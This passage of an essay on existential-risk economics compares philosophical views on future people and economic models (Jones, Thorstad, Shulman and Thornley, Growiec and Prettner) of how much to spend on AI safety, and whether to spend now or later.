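| Option | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | not created |
| 2 | not created | 100 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |

If option 1 is still permissible, we may choose it even though option 3 is better for Amy, makes her and Bobby equally well off, and adds only another good life. A defender can reply that option 3 harms Bobby, who could have had 100. Thornley answers that this is a reason to choose option 2, not to prefer a world where Bobby doesn't exist and Amy is worse off.

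If option 3 is permissible, we may reduce Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 in order to create Amy with a mediocre life. Even total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, forbids this, though its critics often complain that it is too willing to sacrifice particular people to create more. A defender of option 3 can point out that we didn't have to create Bobby at all, but Thornley thinks this doesn't excuse making him so much worse off.

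The remaining possibility is that only option 2 is permissible. But narrow views allowed option 1 before option 3 was available, so adding an option that would be wrong to choose has made option 1 wrong. Thornley compares this to a joke about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who orders apple pie, hears that there is also cherry, and switches to blueberry. The defender's best explanation is that option 1 harms Amy once she could have had 10. But switching to option 2 doesn't help Amy, because she would then never exist.

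Presentism accepts the first two results. It permits all three options, since neither Amy nor Bobby exists yet. Strict necessitarianism also permits all three, because Amy and Bobby are each missing from one of the options. Someone already willing to create Amy instead of Bobby may not find this much harder to accept, though it shows how little guidance these views give on choices that affect only future people.

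Thornley argues against wide views by splitting the choice between Amy and Bobby into two decisions. We first decide whether to create Amy with wellbeing 1, and later whether to create Bobby with wellbeing 100. Any person-affecting view permits either choice in each decision taken alone. But creating Amy and then declining to create Bobby has the same effect on them as choosing Amy over Bobby, which wide views forbid.

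Thornley imagines two levers. Pulling the left one creates Amy, and pulling the right one prevents Bobby's creation. If someone ties the levers together, we face a single choice, and a wide view says that pulling both is wrong. The argument then has three steps:

1. Tying the levers together shouldn't affect what is permissible, so pulling both is also wrong when they are separate. Once we have pulled the left lever, we must not pull the right one.
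2. Past choices shouldn't affect what is permissible either, so we must not pull the right lever even if we never created Amy.
3. Leaving the right lever alone creates Bobby. We are therefore required to create him, which contradicts the principle that every person-affecting view accepts.

A defender of a wide view has to reject one of the first two steps, and the second is the more promising one to reject. Promises and plans often make past choices relevant, and resolute choice depends on this. Thornley replies that this case is different, because Amy's life is settled by the time we decide about Bobby, and Bobby's would be the same whatever we did before. A view on which the past matters here would also have odd implications for a friend who wants a child. If the friend once declined to have a child who would have been happier, they might now be forbidden to have this one, however good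 its life would be.

Some people object that Amy and Bobby are hypothetical, so we shouldn't talk as if they had identities before anyone creates them. But we face the same choices if we instead describe each option by specifying which egg and sperm would be combined, so the problem remains.

The argument makes it hard to treat new happy lives as optional in every case, but it does not establish how much they matter. Thornley suggests that individuals and governments should do more to reduce the risk of extinction, because many of the rival theories give great weight to future generations. He acknowledges that these theories also have drawbacks. Total utilitarianism could require everyone alive today to accept a life barely worth living for a less than one-in-a-million chance of a long and happy human future, a sacrifice that person-affecting views never require.

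### The impersonal view and later risk

On an impersonal view, the stakes depend on how long humanity would otherwise last. Thornley gives an example in which $4,500 can either save a child, who gains 70 years, or raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival would lead to 100 quadrillion lives of 70 years each, the second option adds 700 years of life in expectation and looks ten times as good.

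Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows how much the expected value of the future depends on risk in later centuries. He uses a simple model from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, in which each century of human existence has the same value v and the same chance r of extinction. The expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r, which equals the value of four centuries if the risk is 20% per century and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

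Suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks alone. Our chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival secures this century and the expected future after it, which are together worth v/r. The cut is therefore worth

f × r × v/r = f × v

Even eliminating this century's risk is worth no more than one additional century. Halving a 20% risk is worth the same as halving a 2% risk, because the more dangerous world also has a shorter future to protect.

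In the running example, the impersonal value is still far higher than the presentist one, even with the cap. If 10 billion people live through a century, v is a trillion life-years. Cutting a 20% risk by 0.1 percentage points removes a two-hundredth of it, which is worth 5 billion life-years. If the catastrophe would happen in 2046, a presentist values the same cut at about 240 million life-years, roughly a twentieth as much. If the risk is 1% per century, the cut removes a tenth of it and is worth 100 billion life-years on the impersonal view.

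Thorstad tries several changes to the model. In one, value grows linearly from each century to the next. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth half a century at today's value if the risk is 20% per century, and fifty centuries if it is 0.2%. In another, the risk is cut by a tenth in every future century at once, which is still worth only five ninths of a century when the risk is 20%.

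The result changes when the danger is temporary. If a risk of 20% per century lasts for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts for twenty centuries, the value drops to 0.4 centuries, because humanity will probably not survive to reach the safer period. People who think the present danger is high therefore need a reason to expect it to end soon if they are to place a high value on reducing it.

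Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting the dangerous period to end. He argues that hopes of humanity becoming wiser lack detail, and that settling other planets would help against asteroids more than against dangers that people create. He thinks the best case comes from a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which richer societies spend more on safety, but that model treats consumption as the source of risk, while most pessimists worry about technology. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI would itself end the dangerous period by managing other threats. That may be the most important case for AI safety, and in that case surviving the arrival of AI would be much more valuable than Thorstad's simple model implies.

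Other extinction risks can lower the value of a programme that doesn't reduce them. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, recalculates Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates for a $250 billion biosecurity programme. One of their models gives a cost of $0.13 to $5 per life-year, assuming that humanity will otherwise last a million years. If the total extinction risk is 20% per century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. Likewise, saving the world from AI in 2046 is worth less on an impersonal view if engineered diseases are likely to end it in 2100. The adjustment is smaller for people alive today, since most of their remaining years come before 2100.

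### Whether preventing extinction is uniquely cost-effective

Parfit compared a catastrophe that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. For the people alive at the time, the second is only slightly worse. But Parfit also counted later generations, and he thought the deaths of the last 1% would be a greater loss than the deaths of the first 99%, because nobody would be left to rebuild.

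Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, accept for the sake of argument that all good lives count equally, whenever they are lived, but question the assumption that the population would recover from anything short of extinction. To compare catastrophes, they divide the share of all present and future lives that each would remove by the share of current lives it would remove. Extinction removes 100% of both, so its ratio is 1. If a catastrophe killed half the population but removed only 5% of all present and future lives, its ratio would be 0.1.

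The ratio measures cost-effectiveness only if governments have already spent their safety budgets in the best way for people alive now. Each additional dollar then does equal good for current people whichever danger it goes to, and only the long-run effect separates the options. Three models of how people decide to have children give different answers about that effect:

- If social norms determine family size, losing half the population leaves it half as large indefinitely. The ratio is 1, the same as for extinction.
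- In a Malthusian model, where natural resources limit the population, survivors have more resources each and raise more children until the population recovers. The ratio is below 1.
- In the Barro-Becker model, survivors are richer, which encourages them to have children, but their higher wages make time spent raising children more expensive. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration, the long-run loss is proportionally larger than the original one when more than 13% of people die, and the ratio is highest at about 35%.

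They put more trust in a different result. If a nuclear war destroyed half the world's people and half its factories, machines and other capital, capital per person would be unchanged, and so would wages. In standard economic models, people would then have as many children as before, and the population would stay at half its former size. Alexandrie, in a summary of the 2025 version, calls this an all-factor shock and says that none of the three models predicts a recovery if natural resources also fall by half.

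Alexandrie and Eden illustrate the idea with malaria nets. Saving a life costs about $5,000, and giving the person an average share of the world's capital costs another $40,000. They estimate that spending $100 this way permanently raises the population by a tiny fraction. Multiplying that fraction by an estimated 10^24 future lives, they get 275 billion additional lives, over a thousand times the figure they cite for biosecurity. They warn against taking the number literally, because it requires one economic model of fertility to hold for as long as humanity lasts.

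Their argument gives good reason to worry about catastrophes that leave survivors but is weaker as a guide to AI spending. If Jones is right that governments spend far too little on AI risk even for the sake of people alive now, they haven't balanced their safety budgets, and an additional dollar for AI safety could do more good than the ratio implies. Many AI safety programmes would also reduce the risk of both kinds of catastrophe, so a donor may not have to choose between them.

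### Giving existing people extra weight

Hybrid views fall between the person-affecting and impersonal views. They count everyone but give more weight to people who already exist. According to Thornley, the philosophers Jacob Ross and Larry Temkin have suggested that our obligations depend partly on considerations that aren't person-affecting. A hybrid view can explain why saving a child seems more urgent than creating one, without treating the end of humanity as a loss only to its last generation.

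The weight given to people not yet born makes a large practical difference only when it is small. With an extinction risk of 20% per century, the running example saves about 240 million life-years for people alive today and nearly 5 billion for people not yet born. If a year of life for a person not yet born counts one twentieth as much, the two groups contribute about equally. At one tenth, future people contribute twice as much as people alive today. If the risk is only 1% per century, future people contribute most of the total unless their weight is below about one in 400.

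A hybrid view reduces the problem of the moving cohort but doesn't remove it. Before birth, a child born in 2030 has a twentieth of full weight, compared with zero under presentism. The child's weight still rises to full at birth, so a donor in 2036 may still want to change a plan made in 2026.

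## How much people alive today would pay

If people alive today would pay a lot to reduce AI risk for their own sake, a government could justify the spending without deciding how much future people matter. Jones's 2025 model estimates how much they would pay, and its baseline leaves out the welfare of future generations.

### Jones's condition for optimal spending

The model follows one representative person through a single period of, say, ten years. This person has an income y, consumes c and spends the rest, x, on reducing the risk. At the end of the period a catastrophe kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as spending rises. Survivors go on to a remaining life worth V, and β discounts that life to the present at 1% a year. The person chooses x to maximise

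u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the wellbeing that consumption brings. The best level of spending is the one at which the last dollar does as much good as it costs. It costs u′(c), the wellbeing the person would have got from consuming it. It buys a small fall in risk, −δ′(x), multiplied by the value of the life at stake:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) × c turns this into a condition on s, the share of income spent on safety:

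s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × [βV ÷ (u′(c) × c)]

The left side is spending relative to consumption. On the right, η (eta) measures the effectiveness of spending as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The second factor, δ, is the size of the risk, and the third is the value of remaining life as a multiple of what the person consumes.

Jones gives a rough example using numbers he considers low. He sets η at 0.01, so that doubling the safety budget would lower a 1% risk only to about 0.993%. He values a life at $10 million, or about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumed in 2023. Multiplying these gives s ÷ (1 − s) = 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, where s is the share of income spent on safety. When s is this small, it almost equals s ÷ (1 − s), so people would spend about 1.8% of their income on safety.

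### The baseline and the ageing adjustment

The full model needs a formula for how spending reduces risk. In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's gross domestic product (GDP), the country's yearly output, would halve the removable part. Jones describes this in his August 2025 slides as cutting the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Each further year's GDP would halve the removable risk that remains.

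The catastrophe comes at the end of the period, when everyone is older. For the ten-year baseline, Jones therefore cuts a 40-year-old's remaining years from 40 to 30 and lowers the value of their life proportionally, from $10 million to $7.5 million. Discounting at 1% a year reduces that value to about $6.8 million, or roughly 120 years of consumption.

This rule reduces the value by an eighth over five years, a quarter over ten and half over twenty. Although it leaves out deaths, the reduction is larger than the survival data imply, since people alive today will use up only about 39% of their remaining life-years over twenty years. The rule assumes that a 40-year-old who reaches 60 has exactly 20 years left, but most people who reach 60 can expect more.

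| Case | Optimal spending each year, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe in 5 years | 16.9% |
| Catastrophe in 10 years (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Catastrophe in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Baseline with a risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Baseline with a risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Baseline, but a year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Baseline with one future generation counted | 29.5% |

The last row adds a future generation as large as today's population. Jones values each life in that generation at twice the life of a 40-year-old, because a newborn has about twice as many years left to live.

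He also ran 10 million simulations, drawing each input from a uniform distribution. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, the time until the catastrophe from 5 to 20 years, and the share of the risk that spending could remove from none to all. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs. In 33.1% it was zero, because the risk was too small or spending did too little to reduce it. Counting one future generation raised the average to 18.4% and cut the share of runs with zero spending to 15.0%.

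### Why a later danger lowers yearly spending

If the catastrophe is twenty years away instead of ten, the people at risk will be older when it comes and the benefit is more heavily discounted, so each cut in risk is worth less to them. But they also have twice as many years to pay, so the same protection takes a smaller share of each year's income. Changing one of these effects at a time in Jones's equation shows how much each contributes.

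| Years of spending | Age of the cohort and discounting | Yearly spending |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | as in year 10 | 15.8% |
| 20 | as in year 10 | 13.3% |
| 10 | as in year 20 | 10.4% |
| 20 | as in year 20 | 10.2% |

Ageing and discounting explain more than half of the 5.6-percentage-point fall in total spending. They account for 5.4 points if we change the cohort first, and 3.1 if we change the years of spending first. There is no single correct split because the effects overlap. People who have less to gain also have less use for extra years of spending.

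### A mismatch of units

These percentages are too high for the inputs that produce them. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years' GDP, but Jones calculates that removing the removable half of the risk is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP to the people it protects. They would be paying more than twice that amount to remove only part of that half.

The model seems to mix two units of time. It measures spending as a share of ten years' income but values a life at 180 years of consumption, which is only 18 of those ten-year units. Comparing costs and benefits directly confirms the problem. In the baseline, even the first and most effective dollars cut the risk at a rate of only 0.35 percentage points for each year's GDP spent. At $6.8 million a life, that reduction is worth about $23,500 to each person but costs each at least $56,000, so a population that cared only about itself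 would spend nothing.

With both quantities in the same units, Jones's other inputs give these results:

| Catastrophe in | Lowest risk worth spending on | Yearly spending if the risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.9% | 16.9% of GDP |
| 10 years | 2.4% | 8.3% of GDP |
| 20 years | 3.9% | 1.5% of GDP |

The case for heavy spending therefore depends on a higher risk than Jones's 1%. Many experts put it higher. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Because his simulations allow no risk above 2%, the best level of spending would be zero in more than four fifths of them once the units are made consistent.

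The correction also makes the horizon matter more. Spending on a 5% risk falls by four fifths when the horizon lengthens from ten years to twenty, and ageing and discounting account for between half and four fifths of that fall. Counting future people also makes more difference after the correction. With a 1% risk in ten years, the best level of spending is zero if only people alive today count, but about 4.9% of GDP if one future generation is included.

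Jones's rough case still holds, but for a smaller amount. Its 1.8% is a share of one year's consumption, paid once by each person. Adjusted for ageing and discounting, that is about $680 per American, or $23 billion a year for the whole country if spread over a decade. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a 2025 *New York Times* article, puts worldwide spending on existential risk from AI at a little over $100 million in the previous year. On the rough case, the United States alone should spend about 200 times as much.

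The rough case justifies spending on a 1% risk and the full baseline doesn't, because they make different assumptions about how effective the first dollars are. The rough case fixes η at 0.01, so every doubling of the budget removes the same fraction of the risk, and a dollar reduces risk most when the budget is smallest. In the full model, the thousandth billion dollars is only about 2% less effective than the first. For a field that spends so little, the rough case is probably more accurate, since researchers and regulators would presumably do the most useful work first.

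### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the interests of living Americans already support far more spending on preventing catastrophes than the government does now. They use the method that American agencies apply to safety regulations. They think democratic governments can't base policy on the common argument that extinction would be an overwhelming moral loss because future generations would never exist. Many people don't accept that premise, they argue, and voters would not tolerate the extreme costs that such a policy would impose on people alive today for tiny cuts in risk. Supporters of the argument can still try to persuade other citizens, who may then become willing to pay more for the sake of the future.

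They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century, which are 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. If these are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. If the risk is spread evenly over the century, it is 1.85% a decade. A catastrophe might leave four in nine people alive, so an American's risk of dying in one during the next decade is about 1%, ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

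Shulman and Thornley then list measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their calculation for the United States runs as follows:

1. A cut of 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by 5/9 of that, or 0.055 points.
2. Among 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
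3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If all the benefit comes after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces this to $646 billion.

About 80% of the American life-years saved in 2035 would go to people already alive in 2025, so their share of the benefit is $517 billion. Even on these cautious inputs, the measures pass the test, though with a benefit-to-cost ratio of only 1.3. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which gives a ratio of over 5. Also valuing each life at $11.8 million and using a 3% discount rate raises the ratio to over 20.

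Valuing life-years instead of lives narrows the margin. At $100,000 for a year of healthy life, the cautious case is worth $412 billion. People already alive account for 80% of that, or about $330 billion, which is less than the $400 billion limit and barely more than the $320 billion total for the listed items. The conclusion then depends on the larger cut in risk.

Of the $320 billion, about $300 billion would go to biosecurity and at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance. The ratios are for the whole list, so they can't show what AI safety would achieve by itself. But Shulman and Thornley expect the best measures on the list to have higher ratios than the list as a whole, and a small reduction in risk would be enough to justify the AI spending. If Americans value a life at $10 million, a $10 billion programme is worth its cost if it lowers their risk of death by three in a million.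 With the $7 million value and the 7% discount rate, the required reduction is about eight in a million.

### What a planner would pay or risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a title that uses the popular shorthand for the chance that AI destroys humanity, ask how much risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth. Without AI in control of the economy, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. Under an AI takeover it could grow by 30%, but humanity might die out. In their central case the planner discounts the future at 3% a year and has a risk aversion of 1.5, which means that extra consumption adds less and less to wellbeing and can never push it above a fixed limit. The planner would accept a takeover only in these cases:

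- If it kills everyone immediately or not at all, the chance of extinction must be below 0.28%.
- If extinction is certain but delayed, it must come at least 196 years later.
- If there is a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction, the chance of a delayed one after 50 years must be below 1.2%.

If the danger keeps growing with consumption, the planner never accepts.

The 0.28% depends heavily on how far people's consumption today is assumed to exceed the level at which life stops being worth anything. Growiec and Prettner's results imply a ratio of about 47,000. At a risk aversion of 1.5, this puts people within half a percent of the highest wellbeing that consumption can give, so even explosive growth would add almost nothing. If the ratio were 100 instead, the tolerable risk would be about 6%. A risk aversion of 1, which removes the limit on wellbeing, raises it to 45%. Jones found similar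 sensitivity to risk aversion in a 2024 paper on growth and existential risk.

Growiec and Prettner then suppose that nobody can stop AI and ask what share of consumption the planner would give up every year, forever, to make it safe. They use a risk aversion of 1, because at higher values the planner would give up almost all consumption. To remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption. To remove a 1% chance of immediate extinction and another 1% chance after fifty years, the planner would give up 25% in the central case, and more than 10% under every growth and discount rate they try.

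These shares are the most the planner would pay for complete success. They are only upper limits on a budget, because the model doesn't estimate what safety would cost or how much risk money could remove. They also exceed what people alive today would pay for their own sake, because the planner counts consumption for as long as humanity lasts. In the 87.5% case, nearly two fifths of the welfare at stake comes more than fifty years after the takeover, when over half of today's people will have died. Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in safety is "colossal". The stakes they calculate are high enough for that to be true, but the conclusion also needs evidence that more money would make AI safer.

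### What $10 billion would buy

All three calculations lack that evidence. Jones has no data on effectiveness, so he draws it from a uniform distribution. Shulman and Thornley support their figure of 0.1 percentage points with a thought experiment. They imagine many worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell, and find it plausible that their measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them, but they don't derive that number from anything. The next table converts each assumption into a common unit, treating the effect of money as proportional to the amount spent.

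| Assumption | Risk removed by $10 billion, percentage points | Cost per life saved worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, baseline | 0.0001 | $1.1 million |
| Lewis's 2018 estimate for biosecurity | 0.001 | $120,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious | 0.0025 | $80,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley, preferred | 0.0125 | $16,000 |
| The running example | 0.1 | $1,200 |

The table's highest estimate of how much risk the spending would remove is about 900 times its lowest. Halving the value of a life, or moving the catastrophe from 2036 to 2046, changes the benefit only by a factor of two or less. For an American government that values each citizen's life at $10 million, spending $10 billion is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by at least about 0.0003 percentage points. Every estimate except Jones's meets that threshold.

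Some critics doubt that money would help at all. Gans, an economist who heard Jones present the paper, thinks the only known way to deal with the danger is to slow AI progress dramatically, which he doesn't expect to happen because AI is too valuable. A sudden large increase in spending could also raise the risk, for example by funding research that makes AI more capable as well. Jones's simulations exclude this possibility, since the worst result they allow is that spending has no effect.

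The best reply is that returns on safety spending may diminish steeply. Shulman and Thornley expect this, partly because safety measures overlap. Suppose that a pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading from a laboratory and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, which makes the total risk 1%. Halving either chance first removes half a percentage point of risk, but halving the other then removes only a quarter of a point. If AI safety works the same way, someone can doubt that 8% of GDP would be well spent and still be confident that the first few billion dollars would be.

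### Using the value of a statistical life for extinction

Economists derive the VSL mostly from small risks, often around 1 in 10,000 a year, which workers accept in return for higher wages. Applying it to a 1% risk suggests that people would give up 1.8 years of consumption to avoid that risk. They would give up less, because nobody can give up more than a year's consumption in one year and each further sacrifice hurts more. In Jones's model of wellbeing, someone who had to pay within a year would give up 64% of that year's consumption. Someone who could spread the payments over ten years would give up about 15% each year, or 1.5 years of consumption in total. So for a 1% risk, small-risk values overstate the payment only slightly if people can pay gradually. For a 10% risk, the same method gives 18 years of consumption, but someone paying over ten years would give up about 6.4.

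Large projects also compete with one another. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2015) illustrates this with two future disasters, each of which would halve consumption. A society that faced both would give up 40% of its consumption to prevent one, but only 60%, not 80%, to prevent both. If prevention costs 35% for each disaster, preventing either looks worthwhile on its own, but the society does best by preventing only one. These disasters reduce consumption rather than kill people, but the same competition arises whenever a safety budget takes a large share of income. A country that spends 8% of GDP on AI safety has less to spend on pandemics, though this hardly matters if it spends only $10 billion.

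A catastrophe that kills everyone also differs from many separate deaths. A worker who takes a dangerous job knows that his children will probably outlive him. He might pay more to avoid a danger that would kill them too, and the VSL doesn't include that extra amount. Growiec and Prettner also suggest that humanity may be more averse to a shared risk than each person is to a private one, because births can't make up for extinction. Both points suggest that the VSL is too low for extinction.

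Societies' actual spending suggests that it may be too high. Gans reports that economist Judy Chevalier inferred a value of about $750,000 a life from spending on defence against asteroids. At that value, Shulman and Thornley's measures would fail in the cautious case. With a cut of 0.5 points, they would pass at a 3% discount rate but not at 7%.

Jones's favourite comparison points the same way. During the COVID-19 pandemic, he notes, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP, or $3,400 a person, in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If giving up that output had removed the whole risk, it would imply a value of only about $1.1 million a life. The implied value is higher if the lost output prevented only some of the deaths, and Jones doesn't claim that the country spent the right amount.

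However, low spending on preventing rare disasters is weak evidence of what people want. Shulman and Thornley point out that someone who campaigns for protection bears much of the burden but gets only a tiny part of the benefit, so politicians hear little demand for it. People also find it hard to imagine a global catastrophe. Asteroid budgets may reflect these failures more than a considered view of what a life is worth.

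### American values and cheaper lives

The $10 million value of a life is an American figure, and using it for everyone on Earth inflates the total. Expressing spending as a share of income solves the problem only if the value of a life rises in proportion to income. In that case, a life in a country with a tenth of American consumption would be worth $1 million, still 180 times yearly consumption, and Jones's shares would apply unchanged. If poorer people value safety at a smaller multiple of their yearly consumption because food and housing come first, the shares would be lower.

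American spending on AI safety would also protect people in other countries, who could help pay for it. National calculations leave out this benefit. In the running example, the cut in risk is worth $3.4 trillion to Americans. The other 8 billion people would add about $8 trillion even if they valued their lives at a tenth of the American figure. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that costs $1 trillion and reduces risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious inputs, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worth buying for a group of countries that shared the cost.

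A harder objection is that other programmes save lives for much less, such as malaria nets at around $5,000 a life. To match that, $10 billion spent on AI safety would have to reduce risk by about 0.024 percentage points, roughly twice what Shulman and Thornley's preferred estimate implies. A donor who counts only people alive today, and values their lives equally, should therefore buy nets unless AI safety is considerably more effective than that estimate implies. Counting life-years instead of lives favours nets even more, because they mostly save young children.

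The objection applies less to governments. The United States doesn't choose between AI safety and bed nets when it sets its budget for protecting Americans. The measures Shulman and Thornley propose would cost $2.2 million per American life saved on their cautious figures, and federal agencies approve regulations that cost several times as much per life. Bed nets also can't keep saving lives at $5,000 each no matter how much is spent on them, so the comparison mostly concerns donors.

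People alive today may also be willing to pay to benefit others. Shulman and Thornley want cost-benefit analysis to include this, noting that American regulators have already counted what people without disabilities would pay to make buildings accessible to wheelchair users. If each American would contribute $5 a year to benefit the long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where a small group might survive a catastrophe and rebuild. These refuges would save few people alive today, so they would have almost no value in a calculation that counted only what people would pay for their own survival.

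## Spending the money now or investing it for later

A philanthropist with a fixed fortune can give a dollar to AI safety in 2026, or invest it and give a larger sum in 2036. The main reason to wait is the return on the investment. The main reasons to give now are that the chance to reduce the risk may disappear and that each dollar may buy less protection later.

### When waiting a year pays

Call the yearly return on investments, after inflation, r. Let h be the chance that the opportunity closes during the year, so that money can no longer reduce the risk. Let f be the fraction by which the effect of a dollar falls over the year if the opportunity stays open. Waiting a year is better than spending now if

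(1 + r) × (1 − h) × (1 − f) > 1

For small rates, this is almost the same as r > h + f. The return has to exceed the yearly chance of closure plus the yearly fall in what a dollar achieves. A dollar may achieve less later because researchers have less time to finish their work, or because other donors have already paid for the best projects. It may achieve more later if people learn which projects work, in which case f is negative.

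The $10 billion programme would cut the risk of a catastrophe in 2046 by 0.1 percentage points if it started in 2026. If h is 2% and f is 4%, the funder needs a return of at least 6.3% a year to justify waiting. The table assumes that the cut in risk is proportional to the money spent.

| Plan | Fund when spent | Expected cut in the 2046 risk | Lives saved, people alive today | Lives saved, everyone alive in 2046 |
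|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend in 2026 | $10 billion | 0.100 points | 6.9 million | 9.5 million |
| Invest at 5%, spend in 2036 | $16.3 billion | 0.088 points | 6.1 million | 8.4 million |
| Invest at 10%, spend in 2036 | $25.9 billion | 0.141 points | 9.7 million | 13.4 million |

In both later plans, the money has an 82% chance of still being useful in 2036, and each dollar then achieves 66% of what it does now. A 5% return doesn't make up for that, but a 10% return does.

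Nobody knows h for AI. A rough estimate assumes that money becomes useless once AGI arrives. Metaculus's median arrival date of October 2032 then implies an h of about 11% a year, and the 2050 median from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts implies about 3%. Even if a dollar stayed equally effective until AGI arrived, for investing to match spending now the funder would need an annual return of about 12% under the earlier forecast or 3% under the later one. Shares might well earn 3%, but probably not 12%.

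The rule applies to each dollar separately. Each additional dollar spent in the same year usually achieves less. A large funder should therefore spend in 2026 only until the next dollar would do at least as much good if spent later, and keep the rest.

### What the deaths of people alive today change

At a 5% return, waiting until 2036 saves 12% fewer lives than spending now, whether one counts only people alive today or everyone alive in 2046. At 10%, it saves 41% more on either count. The percentages don't depend on who is counted because the money reduces the same risk in the same year under every plan. If V is the number of lives or life-years at stake in 2046, each plan saves V times its reduction in risk, so V cancels when the plans are compared.

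People who die before 2036 lose nothing from the delay, because they would not have lived to 2046 under any plan. A discount rate on lives cancels out in the same way.

A funder choosing between an early risk and a late one has to account for the people alive today who will die in between. Suppose she can spend $10 billion now against a danger in 2036, or invest it at 5% for thirty years and spend $43 billion against a danger in 2076. If a dollar removes the same amount of risk either way, the later programme saves 17 million of the people alive today and the earlier one saves 7.7 million. But those saved in 2076 will be old by then, so the two programmes save about the same number of life-years, a little over 300 million each. If everyone alive at the time counts, the later programme saves nearly five times as many lives as the earlier one.

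They also matter when waiting leaves an early risk uncovered, which is the usual position with AI, because nobody knows the date. Suppose the catastrophe is equally likely to come in 2031 or 2046. Money spent in 2026 would reduce the risk at both dates, while money spent in 2036 can help only with the later one. If a dollar is otherwise equally effective, the funder needs these returns to justify waiting ten years:

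- 6.7% a year if she counts the lives of everyone alive at each date.
- 8.0% if she counts only the lives of people alive today.
- 9.5% if she counts the life-years of people alive today.

Most of the required return comes from the early danger, however it is calculated. Deaths and ageing add up to about three percentage points, because waiting means going without protection when people alive today have the most to lose.

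### Early work and early dangers

Unlike money, an hour of research can't be saved to earn interest. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked which kinds of work people should do first. His main reason for delaying research on a specific danger is what he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety may later find that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought early research on a specific danger might therefore have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

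Other work is better done early. The sooner people find out that a movement is heading in the wrong direction, the more it helps. Training is also more useful early, since people use their skills for longer. Recruiting can multiply the work available later, and Ord suggested that an early hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred extra hours. Some research also has to start early because its steps must be done in sequence, though he was least certain about this point.

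Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate for the arrival of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. That left 25 to 35 years before most of the risk, so he recommended focusing on recruiting and strategy for the next decade and on more specialist research after that.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a reason to do some of the specialist research sooner. Only people working now can help if AI comes soon, which he defined as within 20 years, but many people will have time to work on its dangers if it comes later, in the following 50. He also assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of success. An extra year of work is then worth less the more work the problem will receive in total.

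On this assumption, three ratios determine how valuable extra work on the early danger is compared with work on the later one. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate them, and the medians were:

- AI coming soon is 0.22 times as likely as AI coming later.
- Work done now is 1.5 times as relevant to the early danger, because people can see it more clearly.
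- The later danger will receive 10 times as much work in total.

Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work on the early danger is about three times as valuable, even though that danger is much less likely. The estimates varied a great deal, with those for the last ratio ranging from 1.4 to 30. At 1.4, work on the later danger is about twice as valuable as work on the early one.

This calculation ignores that work attracts more work. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that effort on each problem keeps growing exponentially, so that a 1% increase today is still a 1% increase when the danger arrives. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has received so far. His colleagues' median estimate was that the later danger had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, a modest advantage for work on the later danger. He thought the right answer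 was somewhere between the two models' results and tentatively concluded that people were paying too little attention to AI coming soon.

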